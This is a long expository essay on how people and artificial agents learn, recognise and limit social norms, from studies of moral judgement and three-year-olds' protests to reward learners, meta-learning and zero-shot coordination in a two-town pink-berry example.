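People treat many rules that protect nobody as moral rules in at least some respects. Kelly and colleagues review several cases. In 1987 Mordecai Nisan found that children in traditional Arab villages in Israel gave mostly moral answers about mixed-sex bathing and calling a teacher by his first name. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues found in 1993 that poorer people in Brazil and the United States strongly condemned cleaning a toilet with the national flag, even in private. Shaun Nichols asked Americans about disgusting breaches of table manners. Children called them serious, wrong whatever the authorities said, and wrong everywhere. College students also called them serious and wrong whatever the authorities said, but not wrong everywhere, so people can make some of these judgments without the others.

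Nichols attributes these results to emotion. He argues that people learn the content of all rules from others, but treat a rule as moral when breaking it arouses strong negative feelings. If he is right, a child in A who learns to find the pink berry revolting may conclude that people in B are wrong to eat it.

A false belief about harm could have the same effect. The Hadza of Tanzania reserve certain cuts of meat for *epeme* men, who have shown that they can hunt big game. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* (Gonzalez-Cabrera, 2022) notes that a Hadza hunter may believe that anyone else who eats this meat will fall seriously ill or die. Such a hunter should say that permission makes no difference, because no elder can make the meat safe. The people of A would say the same about the berry if they still believed that it once made a child ill. Turiel's questions therefore measure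 how far someone thinks a rule reaches, and people can think that a taboo based on a false belief reaches as far as the ban on murder.

### Is harm always wrong everywhere?

Kelly and colleagues challenged the other half of the classic finding, that people judge harm to be wrong everywhere and regardless of what authorities say. They pointed out that almost all the harmful acts in earlier studies came from the playground, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers. They therefore surveyed 1,635 adults online, using a wider range of examples. Each participant read two versions of one story and said whether the act was OK in each. In six of the nine sets of stories, the versions differed in whether the authorities allowed the act.

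| Harmful act | Share who called it OK when authorities allowed it | Share who called it OK when authorities forbade it |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing commandos in training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Time and place also affected participants' judgments. Many accepted that a ship's officer might whip a drunken sailor 300 years ago but not in 2004. Slavery was judged OK by 11% when the story was about ancient Greece and Rome and by 7% when it was about the American South. Eating parts of dead relatives at funerals was acceptable to 74% when foreign cultures did it and to 56% when a group in Northern California did. This last result is a problem for Nichols's account, on which people should condemn a disgusting practice everywhere.

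The survey shows that people do not treat every rule against hurting others as universal. It is weaker evidence that they think the wrongness of harm is local, because about nine in ten participants condemned slavery in both settings. The order of the two versions also affected answers in most of the stories, and Kelly and colleagues were unsure how to interpret this.

Answers to the questions about authority are also hard to interpret, because permission changes more than the rule. A sergeant who abuses trainees against orders is disobedient as well as violent. Trainees on a course that officially includes mock interrogations may have agreed to rough treatment. Someone could believe that hurting people without good reason is wrong everywhere and still answer differently in the two cases. Similarly, someone who thinks it wrong everywhere to endanger other drivers will advise driving on the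 right in Chicago and on the left in London.

In the main reply, *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, Piazza and Sousa (2016) similarly object that many participants thought harm was justified in military training or as punishment. They defend the narrower claim that people who see a harmful act as an injustice or a violation of basic rights judge it wrong everywhere, whatever the authorities say.

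### The same dispute in seven societies

Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) tested that narrower claim better in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*. They asked people in California, Storozhnitsa and five small-scale societies about seven acts that look plainly unjust, such as a man battering his wife without provocation. Participants rated each act on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They then rated it again, supposing that an important person had approved of it, or that it had happened long ago, or far away.

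The researchers argue that people gain from condemning wrongs mainly through their reputation among those around them. They therefore expected people to condemn distant wrongs less severely, a pattern they call moral parochialism, and they found some of it in all seven societies.

Piazza and Sousa reanalyzed the same data to count how often people reversed their judgments. Depending on the society and the question, between 77% and 98% of the answers that began as "bad" or "extremely bad" stayed on the bad side of the scale. The lowest figure came from the Tsimane, a people of Bolivia, for acts that happened long ago. In every society, most answers did not become milder at all.

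In *Moral parochialism misunderstood* (2016), Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues reply that they predicted only that people would condemn distant wrongs less, not that people would approve of them. If people were just answering inconsistently, about as many answers should have become harsher as milder. But answers that became milder outnumbered those that became harsher by more than four to one after an authority's approval, more than nine to one for acts long ago and more than eleven to one for acts far away. Piazza and Sousa's figures imply a smaller ratio in the same direction, about three to one overall. When Fessler and colleagues reduced the scale to "bad" and "not bad", as their critics preferred, the pattern still held in six of the seven societies.

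Both sides seem to be right about what they measured. People condemn an act less strongly when it is distant or approved of, but the share who still call it bad is the better guide to how far they think the rule reaches. Someone in California can be less upset by a beating on the other side of the world without thinking it is acceptable for husbands there to beat their wives. On average, about a tenth of the answers switched from bad to not bad. Some participants who switched may have thought the rule did not apply, while others may have assumed that an important person who approved of a beating knew something they didn't.

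### Injustice or harm

Later experiments support that second explanation. Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues had asked participants about two people who disagree about a stabbing. Participants were less inclined to say that one of the two must be mistaken when one came from a remote tribe or another planet. Sousa and colleagues repeated the experiment with 615 American adults and got a similar result, but their participants also doubted that the tribesman or the alien had understood the act. They doubted, for example, that either knew the victim did not want to be stabbed.

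Sousa and colleagues then told participants that the victim was innocent and unwilling, and gave them a choice of answers. When both parties were American, 82% said that only the person who condemned the act was right. This fell to 74% when the other party was from the tribe, and to 53% when the other was an alien who felt neither pain nor love. In a further experiment, the figure was 70% for an alien that felt no pain but understood that people dislike it, and 48% for one that didn't understand this. Much of the apparent tolerance of another culture's morals therefore came from doubt that both sides were judging the same act.

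The last two experiments tested whether injustice determines how far people apply a rule. Participants read about the Mamilons, an invented Amazonian people who approve of a certain killing or stabbing. They then judged whether an outsider was correct to say that the act is wrong regardless of what the Mamilons think.

| Act that the Mamilons approve of | Outsider is correct, first experiment | Outsider is correct, second experiment |
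|---|---|---|
| A father kills his healthy child because he finds the child ugly | 88% | 92% |
| A father kills his suffering child, who has a deadly contagious disease | 58% | 37% |
| A man stabs an innocent person against that person's will | 88% | 81% |
| A man stabs a youth as a rite of passage | 66% | 43% |
| An elder stabs a youth to punish him for robbery | not tested | 47% |

How unjust participants thought an act was predicted their answers well, but how much pain they thought it caused did not. This explanation risks being circular, since calling an act unjust comes close to calling it wrong. Sousa and colleagues reply that their hypothesis is precise rather than trivial, and the weak link between pain and participants' answers does rule out the simpler view that people generalise any rule against causing pain. They acknowledge testing only a few acts, and only on Americans recruited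 online.

For a learner, however, injustice is a harder clue to use than harm. A child can see that someone is hurt, but to recognize an injustice she also has to know whether the victim agreed to the harm or deserved it, which may depend on local customs she hasn't learned yet.

### Whom three-year-olds correct

Turiel's interviews rely on what children say about imaginary cases. Other researchers let a puppet do something unexpected and watch whether children object.

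Children sometimes object even when there is no rule. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016), 48 German three-year-olds took part in each of two experiments. An adult found two objects in a bag and used one to move the other in an odd way, for example by dragging a piece of bark towards herself with a hooked branch. She did this once, either as a demonstration for the child, on purpose while apparently paying the child no attention, or by accident with an "Oops!". A puppet that had been "asleep" then got a similar result with a different movement. Each child saw four such scenes, and so could protest in 0 to 4 of them.

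| What the adult did | Average with tools from the adult's own bag | Average with junk from a rubbish bag |
|---|---|---|
| Showed the child on purpose | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| Acted on purpose, ignoring the child | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| Acted by accident | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Protest was several times as common after deliberate acts as after accidents, even when the objects were rubbish and the adult seemed to be improvising. Schmidt and colleagues call the children "promiscuous normativists", who see norms where none exist. A warm-up had encouraged the children to correct the puppet, but every child did it, so it cannot explain the difference between conditions.

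The tendency is modest. With the rubbish, even children who had watched a deliberate demonstration protested in fewer than one scene in four, although some may have been too shy to speak up. The count included objections like "You should not do it this way!" as well as milder reactions, such as showing the puppet the adult's method or telling an adult that the puppet did it differently.

Schmidt and colleagues conclude that children think these invented norms apply to everyone equally. Their experiments do not establish this, because the puppet never came from a different group.

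In an earlier experiment, reported in *Young children enforce social norms selectively depending on the violator's group affiliation* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2012), three-year-olds watched members of their own group and outsiders break different kinds of rules. Rakoczy and Schmidt summarise the results in *The Early Ontogeny of Social Norms*. When someone harmed another without reason, the children protested whichever group the offender came from. When someone played a game the wrong way, they protested significantly more if the player belonged to their own group. They objected equally to insiders and outsiders who did a task inefficiently.

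If the children had simply cared less about outsiders, or felt shyer with them, they should also have protested less when outsiders did harm, but they didn't. So three-year-olds already seem to think that the rules of a game apply to fewer people than the ban on harm does. But they may instead have thought that the game's rule applied to outsiders too, and excused them for not knowing it. To test this, researchers could let the outsider learn the rule before breaking it.

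Children of this age also limit rules to a setting. Rakoczy and Schmidt describe pretend games in which a stone counts as soap. Two- and three-year-olds correct a player who treats the stone as something else, but they accept the same act from someone who has announced a different game. It is less clear whether they realise the rules could have been different. Rakoczy and Schmidt suggest that young children may first see social rules as something like facts of nature. If so, the children would resemble the isolated society in Burge's example.

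### From "they do" to "they should"

Children who know about two groups can also treat each group's habits as rules for its members. In 2017 Steven Roberts, Susan Gelman and Arnold Ho told children aged 4 to 13, and adults, about two invented peoples, again called the Hibbles and the Glerks, who did harmless things differently, such as eating different kinds of berries. They then introduced individuals who acted like the other group, such as a Hibble who ate the Glerks' kind of berry. Children disapproved of these individuals, younger children more than older ones. In a follow-up experiment, the disapproval depended on what the group usually did rather than on what individuals usually did.

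These children went too quickly from "Hibbles eat this" to "Hibbles should eat this", but they expected each group to follow its own custom rather than everyone to eat the same thing. The junk experiments may have had a different result because children who saw one adult use a branch had no evidence that other people did it differently, while those who heard about Hibbles and Glerks knew from the start that the two groups had different habits.

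A child from town A could misjudge how far its berry taboo reaches in two ways. If she thinks it applies to everybody, she will disapprove of people in B who eat berries. If she thinks it applies to people from A, she won't object to them but may disapprove of a friend from home who moves to B and starts eating berries there.

### Agreement as evidence

Adults also use the level of agreement to judge how far a rule reaches. They are more likely to treat a moral claim as true for everyone if they hear that the vast majority accept it than if they hear that only a bare majority do. Ayars and Nichols report several experiments with this result in *Rational learners and metaethics*, and argue that it can be reasonable to use consensus this way.

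For example, suppose twenty people each say whether an act is wrong. If the question has one answer for everybody, that answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and each person has an 80% chance of giving it. If the answer depends on the individual, each person is equally likely to say yes or no. When eighteen of the twenty agree, the odds that there is one answer rise by a factor of about 380, and when they split eleven to nine, those odds fall by a factor of about 41.

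If all twenty people live in A, they are just as likely to agree when the answer depends on the town as when one answer holds everywhere. Their agreement is strong evidence that the answer is not a matter of personal taste, but, like the scoldings in A, it is no evidence about whether the same answer holds in B.

Copying weakens the evidence from agreement between people, as it does between towns. Becklloyd and Sytsma (2019) point out in *Simulating Metaethics* that the argument from consensus rests on substantive assumptions, and they examine whether people form their moral beliefs independently. In the example above, if all twenty people had taken their view from the same two elders, their agreement would count as only two opinions and multiply the odds by just 1.36. People get their moral beliefs mostly from parents, neighbours and religious teachers, so copying is probably the normal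 case.

Divided opinion is ambiguous too, because people might split evenly either when the answer depends on the person or when there is a single answer that is hard to find. People disagreed for centuries about medical questions that turned out to have a single answer.

The link between consensus and universalism may also have a social cause. Moss (2025) presents evidence that calling a moral claim objectively true or relative signals how much disagreement the speaker will tolerate. Someone who calls a divisive issue relative may be trying to get on with both sides, whereas almost nobody takes offence at hearing that murder is wrong for everyone. Such social motives could produce the link even if nobody weighed evidence, although this does not show that people never do.

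### Assuming that a rule holds everywhere

Nichols (2021), in *Rational Rules*, argues that people with no evidence about other groups assume universalism by default, and that they give it up, at least when they reflect, if they find that few others agree. May's *Review of Nichols* points out that learners tend to infer a narrow rule unless they have evidence for a broader one. These claims are compatible because a rule can be narrow in one respect and broad in another. If adults in A scold only boys for eating the berry, a child may infer that the rule covers only boys, and still assume that boys in B must obey it.

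Nichols doubts that the evidence justifies the default, but thinks the default may be useful. Simulations in *The meta-wisdom of crowds* (2021) partly support this. Populations inclined towards universalism settled coordination problems faster and earned more in total than relativist ones. The universalist populations also preserved inequalities and eliminated diversity. The default should therefore be more useful to a child who stays in A than to one who moves to B.

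## Whether an agent can recognise others' norms without modelling their minds

A child who stays in town A needs only one rule about pink berries. If she starts visiting town B, she needs two. It is less clear how much she has to understand about other people to keep the two rules separate, because that depends on what counts as recognising another town's norm.

At the least, she could act differently in the two towns, leaving the berry alone in A and eating it in B, which is *switching*. She could also predict that people in A will punish anyone who eats the berry and that people in B won't, which is *forecasting*. Or she could represent that a particular person thinks eating the berry is wrong, which is *attributing*. She could then predict the behaviour of a newcomer who is mistaken about which town they are in.

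Switching and forecasting need no model of anyone's mind. Attributing does, or at least it needs something that does the same job.

### Switching with and without a marker

Suppose that eating a pink berry is still worth 1 and a fine still costs 3, but the people of A have become stricter and now fine nine eaters in ten. The people of B never fine anyone for it. A berry is then worth 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −1.7 on average in A, and 1 in B. If a Q-learner with no group marker has a share f of its meals in A, and tries berries equally often in both places, its single estimate settles at about

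−1.7f + (1 − f) = 1 − 2.7f

This is positive only if f is below 1/2.7, or about 0.37.

| Share of meals in A | Estimated value of eating | What the learner does | Points per meal | Points per meal with a marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.46 | Eats in both towns | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| 37% | 0 | Has no preference | 0 | 0.63 |
| 50% | −0.35 | Abstains in both towns | 0 | 0.50 |
| 80% | −1.16 | Abstains in both towns | 0 | 0.20 |

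Once the learner avoids the berry everywhere, it never discovers that B permits it. Occasional experiments do not help while it keeps travelling, because every berry it tries, in any place, updates the same estimate. Moving to B for good helps, but slowly. A learner that arrives from A with an estimate of −1.7 and a learning rate of 0.1 has to eat ten berries before the estimate rises above 0. If it picks at random in a tenth of its meals, it eats a berry in one meal out of twenty, so the ten berries take about 200 meals. Learning to avoid the berry is much faster, and a learner that values it at 1 stops eating it after four fines in a row.

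With a marker, the learner's separate estimates settle at −1.7 for A and 1 for B. It now follows the local rule in both towns, though it doesn't model anyone's mind. It would learn the same thing from thorns that hurt as much and as often as the fines. Visiting more towns also doesn't help it predict the rule in the next one, because its estimate for each new town starts at whatever value the designer chose.

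So switching is weak evidence that an agent recognises a norm. It still keeps the agent out of trouble, and some of what people do may be no more than this. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* cites experiments with economic games in which people gave more to others after exposure, in the laboratory or in ordinary life, to institutions that punish people for not giving. But they were no more likely to punish others who gave too little. We would expect this if the institutions had taught them that giving was in their interest without convincing them that it was right. However, punishing is unpleasant and sometimes costly, so some of them may have believed in the rule and left its enforcement to others.

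### Forecasting what each town punishes

Besides switching, agents in the Classifier Norm Model can use the public record of zaps to predict punishment even for acts they have never tried. An agent that abstains can therefore escape the trap above by seeing that people in B eat the berry without being zapped, but only if the classifier can tell the towns apart.

Suppose one classifier learns from the records of both towns. In each town, half of the agents within range have just eaten a pink berry. Others zap 90% of these eaters in A and none in B, and nobody zaps anyone else. The classifier's loss is lowest when it predicts the actual frequency of zaps for each type of case. If its input does not show the town, it cannot distinguish eaters in A from eaters in B, so it averages their zap rates. Vinitsky and colleagues gave cases with a zap the same total weight as cases without one, which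 raises the prediction.

| Share of records from A | Predicted chance of a zap for eaters, cases weighted equally | The same with Vinitsky and colleagues' weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.86 |

Zapping an eater earns a bonus only if the prediction is at least 0.5. If every case is weighted equally and half of the records come from A, agents in A would be penalised for enforcing their own taboo. With the other weighting, agents in B would earn a bonus for punishing something B permits, even if only a tenth of the records came from A. They would presumably start punishing it, and their zaps would enter the record and make the prediction come true. A's taboo would then have spread to B because of a missing input.

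If the input does show the town, the problem disappears. With equal numbers of records and the second weighting, the ideal prediction for eaters is 0.97 in A and 0 in B. The designer would not need to add a special label, because red soil in A and grey soil in B would be enough.

Such an agent has learned that different groups punish different acts, but its classifier does not represent what anyone in group A thinks about berries. Oldenburg and Tan's agents, by contrast, model minds but cannot recognise that groups have different norms, so an agent can have either ability without the other.

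### Working out which town this is

Markers are often missing. A traveller who arrives at night may not know whether a town is like A or like B, and has to find out from what happens next. Research on *memory-based meta-learning* suggests that an agent can do this without an explicit model of the two possibilities.

In this method, researchers train a recurrent neural network, whose internal activity carries over from one step to the next and so works as a memory. They give it a long series of tasks from one family and adjust its weights with ordinary methods after each batch. Then they fix the weights and give the network a new task from the same family, so it can store what it learns only in its activity. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, argue that this training pushes the network towards Bayesian inference about which task it is in. Its memory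 comes to hold sufficient statistics, summaries of past observations that contain everything relevant to the next decision.

In the berry example, suppose an agent trains by visiting thousands of unmarked towns for ten meals each. Half of the towns fine nine in ten berry eaters, as A does, and the rest never fine anyone. On arrival, a berry is worth −0.35 on average, so an agent staying for only one meal should not eat it. On a longer visit, the agent should try one. If someone fines it, the town must be like A and the agent should stop. If nobody does, the probability that the town is like A falls from 0.5 to 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09, and the next berry is worth about 0.75.

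An agent that eats until someone fines it earns about 4.1 points per visit on average. An agent that can see a marker earns 5, and a Q-learner with a single estimate earns 0 because it abstains. To eat until fined, the network only has to remember whether anyone in this town has fined it yet. This strategy earns more than any other, so training on reward alone should lead the network to it.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on prediction tasks and on bandit tasks, where an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown chances of reward. The trained networks behaved much like the optimal Bayesian agent. Their computational structure was also similar, in that each system could approximately simulate the other. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) stresses that networks learn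 to do this without ever seeing an indicator of which task they are in, like a traveller without a marker. It also describes models that, after training on 25 billion tasks in simulated three-dimensional worlds, adapted to new tasks within seconds or minutes.

This makes the distinction between model-free learning and the alternatives less clear. The training method only strengthens behaviour that has led to reward, but the trained agent behaves as if it had a list of possible towns and a probability for each. Unlike the Q-learner with a marker, it has also learned something about how towns vary. In effect, it has a prior about new towns, much like the one that the hierarchical models in an earlier section need.

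According to *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), the match with Bayesian prediction holds provided that the network is expressive enough and its training fully converges. The prior covers only the kinds of town that the agent trained on. If no training town fined people for eating blue berries, a network that has just eaten a pink berry without being fined may badly misjudge the risk of eating a blue one. The inference also has to be worth learning, which it may not have been for Köster and colleagues' berry planters.

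Even when the agent correctly infers which town it is in, this doesn't show that it represents what any of the townspeople believe, because it could use the same method to infer the wind direction.

### How much mind-reading people need

Some philosophers and psychologists think that people, too, follow norms mostly without modelling minds. Andrews (2009), in *Understanding Norms Without a Theory of Mind*, argues that, contrary to the usual view, an understanding of norms comes before a theory of mind. She defines a theory of mind as the ability to explain an act by the actor's reason for it, where a reason consists of a belief and a desire or similar attitude.

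Her argument starts from everyday prediction. People expect others to act as they themselves would, or as those others have acted before, or in line with the others' character or social role. A diner can expect the waiter to take the order without considering what the waiter believes. Thinking about reasons can even make predictions worse. In an experiment by Wilson and LaFleur, students predicted whether they would act in a friendly way towards another student. Those asked to consider their reasons made more confident but less accurate predictions.

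These shortcuts fail when someone acts out of character. If a normally calm colleague shouts obscenities at a girl in the street, an onlooker deciding whether to step in has to work out why. But to see that his behaviour needs explaining, the onlooker must already have some sense of how people ought to behave. Andrews concludes that at least an implicit understanding of norms comes before a theory of mind.

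In the case of the two towns, most of this supports the claim that an agent can forecast behaviour without modelling minds. "People in A's colours scold berry-eaters" is a stereotype about a social group, and it predicts well without referring to beliefs. The argument is weaker on how an agent gets from noticing something odd to understanding a norm. Andrews accepts that some exceptions are just unusual, such as the first left-handed person a child meets, and says that an exception reveals a norm only if it makes observers look for the person's reasons. An agent could likewise be surprised by a berry-eater in A simply because it has never seen one.

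Andrews adds evidence from primates. Some capuchin monkeys gradually develop a ritual of putting their fingers into each other's nostrils or even eye sockets, which requires both to be careful. In some chimpanzee groups that hunt monkeys together, the animal that did most to catch the prey gets the most meat. In 2009, Andrews saw no evidence that any non-human species could explain behaviour in terms of reasons, so if these are norms, the animals follow them without a theory of mind.

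Whether they are norms is less certain. Monsó and Moore (2023), in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, find little evidence that chimpanzees enforce anything on behalf of others. In one experiment, chimpanzees looked longer at videos of unfamiliar chimpanzees killing an infant than at videos of aggression between adults, but only one viewer became visibly agitated.

### Heyes's account and its critics

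In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes attributes human norm psychology to two kinds of process. Implicit processes, which people share with many animals, track how often acts occur and what follows from them, without representing what anyone expects. She argues that young children have only these. Explicit processes, which do represent expectations, develop later, mostly through conversation.

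An explicit process need not involve mind-reading either. Heyes points out that people can think of an expectation as something in an individual's head or as something that belongs to a group or a situation, as in "in A, one doesn't eat those". The second way of thinking is forecasting put into words. Cultures seem to differ in how much they rely on each. On the island of Nguna in Vanuatu, 38% of children aged 12 to 14 failed a standard false-belief test, in which children predict where someone will look for an object that was moved while that person was away. Children in the United States usually pass it at four or five. If the test is even roughly accurate, people can take part in a community's norms for years while making little use of the ability to represent beliefs, though failing one test does not show that these children lack that ability.

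Heyes also reinterprets the experiments in which three-year-olds protest when a puppet does something differently from an adult. She suggests that the children may dislike the unfamiliar movement, and may have learned that saying words like "No!" and "must" changes what others do. To test this, researchers could reward children for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If Heyes is right, the children should then protest when the puppet copies the adult. If they are thinking about a rule, the rewards should make little difference.

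Birch (2023) challenges this account most directly in *Affect Is at the Heart of Norm Psychology*. He imagines talking to a colleague whose contract he knows is about to end. Saying nothing would be much easier, and he keeps telling himself not to bring it up, but the pressure to be honest builds until he feels he has to. Explicit reasoning cannot explain this, since his reasoning favours silence, and neither can a liking for predictable situations. Birch thinks model-free learning fails too, because he expects only discomfort from speaking. He suggests that people may unconsciously simulate what will happen, including how the colleague will feel on opening the letter.

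This is less decisive than it looks, because a model-free learner acts on how an action has turned out in the past. A person whose honesty has usually brought approval could therefore feel drawn to being honest even when this conversation will go badly. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, replies that such a person would feel an ordinary conflict, like being unable to decide whether to change queues in a supermarket. If Birch is right about the simulations, however, even quick, unreflective norm-following involves some modelling of other people.

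Monsó and Moore argue that if norms require only complying with and enforcing regularities, many simple animals might have them, but if norms also require talk about what is right, animals are excluded by definition. They mention female fruit flies, which copy one another's choice of mates and so create local traditions. Heyes accepts that some animals may have norms, but she requires both compliance and enforcement, and copying among flies is not enforcement. In her example, which is close to the pink berry, newcomers to a group of vervet monkeys take on the group's food preferences. This is normative only if they do so because the others reward the usual choice or punish a different one. The others need not intend to teach the newcomers anything, or realise that their own diet is typical of the group.

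For the two towns, the most important objection to Heyes's model is that it barely covers groups. Kish Bar-On and Lamm pointed out that nearly every definition of a norm refers to a group, and called for an account of how people think about group membership. Heyes agrees that the model needs one. Her implicit processes could produce a good switcher, since they record what follows from an act in each setting. But the model does not explain how a child comes to see the people of B as a group with its own rules.

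Part of this dispute is about the word "norm". Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, argue that the debate over whether animals have norms is stuck because each side looks for a different ingredient, such as a mental rule, a feeling or a shared goal. They suggest that people probably sustain their norms by several mechanisms that vary by norm and by person. If so, asking what a given agent can predict is more useful than asking whether it has norms.

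### Norms that spread through beliefs about norms

Rosaria Conte, Giulia Andrighetto, Marco Campennì and other researchers in Rome took the opposite view from Heyes. They held that a norm is a behaviour that spreads because commands and beliefs about it spread, and they built an agent called EMIL-A around this idea. *How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better* (Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte, 2013) explains how EMIL-A recognises a norm.

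The agent records who did or said something, what the act was, and whether the input was a behaviour, a plain statement, a request or a judgement about what one must or should do. Only such a judgement, for example "You mustn't eat those berries", creates a candidate norm. If the agent then observes enough others acting accordingly, the candidate becomes a normative belief. If it finds no support within a fixed time, it drops the candidate.

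This procedure avoids two mistakes. Suppose nobody in B eats a certain root because it tastes foul. An agent that only counts behaviour might mistake this for a rule, but a norm recogniser will not, because nobody says that eating the root is wrong. If a visitor from A tells the people of B that eating the berries is wrong, a recogniser in B will form a candidate norm, then drop it because the people of B keep eating them.

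A normative belief in EMIL-A specifies that an act is forbidden, obligatory or permitted in a certain scenario for a certain set of agents. It can therefore represent the norm's scope, which a Q-learner's estimates cannot. Although EMIL-A's designers put beliefs at the centre of their theory, the agent needs beliefs only about norms, and can make sophisticated forecasts of others' behaviour without attributing beliefs to them.

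Cecconi and colleagues compared agents with and without this ability in a simple grid world, using a version of EMIL-A in which norm recognition alone drives decisions. Agents move around and paint cells red, black or grey. At any moment an agent may try to clash as little as possible with nearby colours or to copy its neighbours, and norm recognisers may instead follow the norm most prominent for them. Red and black clash by 2 per cell, while grey clashes with either by 0.75. An agent that sees four red and four black cells therefore causes a clash of 8 by painting red or black, but only 6 by painting grey. If it sees only red, painting red causes no clash.

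Without norm recognisers, every run ended with a single colour, which could be any of the three. With them, some runs ended with two or three colours. The number of runs that ended with two colours grew in proportion to the share of recognisers, and grey was always one of the two. Cecconi and colleagues conclude that norms can preserve the variety that imitation removes.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of beliefs, because recognisers also sent each other messages such as "You must use red", so they had more information as well as a different way of handling it. A world that is half red and half grey also does not show that agents on the red side recognise a grey norm on the other side. Hu and Leung's Q-learners formed different local conventions too, without any beliefs about norms.

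Andrighetto and Cecconi (2010), in *The Complex Loop of Norm Emergence*, report that when simulated agents moved between separate social settings, imitators never settled stably on one behaviour, while norm recognisers did. *Normal = Normative?* (Andrighetto, Campennì and colleagues, 2009) describes a related simulation in which a barrier suddenly stopped agents from moving between settings. The recognisers then formed new norms more easily, and these did not have to match what most agents were doing.

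A likely reason for the first result is that a recogniser keeps its beliefs when it moves, while an imitator copies whoever is nearby. The researchers count the resulting agreement as success, but keeping those beliefs could be a handicap for an agent that travels between A and B. An imitator from A will eat berries in B as soon as it sees others do so, which is the correct behaviour there. A recogniser will do the same if it believes the ban applies only in A, but will go on abstaining if it has stored the ban without that limit. The barrier produces something closer to the two towns, since agents confined to separate settings can form separate norms. Observing what such agents do when they meet again would test whether they recognise each other's norms better than measuring whether they reach agreement.

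### Telling the three apart

The three abilities lead to different predictions only in cases new to the agent. With enough practice, a reward learner can pass almost any single test. A tester should therefore let the agent learn about both towns from ordinary residents, then introduce an unusual person and record the agent's first prediction. A pure switcher makes no predictions about others, so it fails any test that isn't about its own behaviour.

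Suppose a visitor in B's colours eats a berry in A. An agent that has linked punishment to the place will expect a fine, while one that has linked it to the eater's colours will not. Without visitors, place and colours always occur together, so both agents look equally competent. Neither prediction requires a model of minds, and which one is correct depends on whether A's rule applies to visitors.

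An encounter with an unmarked stranger tests whether the agent can predict someone's norms without a marker of their community. On the road between the towns, someone in plain clothes scolds a child for eating a pink berry. If town A bans both pink berries and a certain mushroom, an agent that has learned which bans go together should expect the stranger to object to the mushroom too. A classifier that relies on place or clothing colour has no basis for this prediction. A network trained across many communities could make it, because one scolding is good evidence of where the stranger comes from.

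People who have changed groups are harder to predict. Suppose two people in B grew up in A, and both now eat pink berries. One has come to think A's ban is silly. The other still thinks eating the berries is wrong but does not want to offend her hosts. Their behaviour in B is the same, so an agent that goes by place, origin or past conduct will make the same prediction for both. If each goes back to A and finds a berry bush with nobody around, the first will probably eat and the second will not. An agent that has overheard their opinions could predict this if it represents the norm each person holds separately from the norm each follows.

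The case of a mistaken newcomer shows most clearly how attributing differs from forecasting. Two travellers from A, both wearing A's colours, stand next to a berry bush in B. Both know that B permits eating the berry and are happy to eat it there. One read the signpost on the way in, but the other slept through the journey and thinks he is still in A.

| What the agent uses to predict | Traveller who read the signpost | Traveller who slept |
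|---|---|---|
| The place | Eats | Eats |
| The traveller's colours | Abstains | Abstains |
| Where the traveller thinks he is | Eats | Abstains |

An agent could still pass by luck or by using a simpler rule. Andrews raises this problem about an experiment by Onishi and Baillargeon, in which infants looked longer when an adult searched for an object where it was instead of where she had left it. Some researchers concluded that infants understand false beliefs, but the infants may only have learned that people look for things where they left them. Similarly, an agent might rely on the rule that people who have just woken up follow the customs of the last place they saw.

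The remedy is to vary the cause of the traveller's mistake. Someone may have turned the signpost, a guide may have lied, or the traveller may have slept through the journey and then heard the truth from a passer-by. An agent that represents where the traveller thinks he is can handle all these cases, but one that has learned a separate rule for each will fail when it meets a new one.

This ability also matters for predicting punishment. Suppose a man from B eats a berry in A because he believes he is still at home. The people of A may let him off once they understand this. Andrews thinks such excuses are a large part of what a theory of mind is for, since a reason can justify an act and show where a rule needs an exception. To predict when A will be lenient, an agent must either track what offenders know or have seen enough excuses to learn which ones work.

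An agent trained only on reward might still come to attribute norms to others. If its training included many travellers who were mistaken in many different ways, and it earned more reward by predicting them correctly, the argument of Ortega and colleagues suggests that its memory would come to track where each traveller thinks he is, because that best predicts what he will do. Researchers could check this with the method that Mikulik and colleagues used on simpler tasks. They would build a second agent that explicitly represents each traveller's beliefs, then test whether each agent's internal states are enough to simulate the other agent.

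## What goes wrong when groups with different conventions must coordinate

An agent that never leaves its group can treat the group's conventions as the only way to act and lose nothing. It runs into trouble when it has to work with agents that learned different conventions, even if they all want the same outcome and no agent punishes another.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, show this with simulated traffic. Ten agents move around a grid, gaining 1 point for each goal they reach and losing 5 for each collision with another agent. They learn by *self-play*, training only with one another. Over 20 training runs, some groups came to drive on the left and others on the right. Both kinds of group did well, but an agent moved from one kind to the other scored lower.

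Researchers call this kind of test *cross-play*. Doing well in it is the problem of *zero-shot coordination*, in which agents that trained separately must cooperate without first talking or practising together.

### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to a game with ten levers. Two players who can't communicate each pull one lever. If they pull the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they score nothing.

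Two agents that train together will settle on one of the nine better levers, and chance decides which. Now pair two agents from separate training runs. Whichever lever the first agent pulls, the second pulls the same one with probability 1/9, so

expected payoff = 1/9 × 1 + 8/9 × 0 ≈ 0.11

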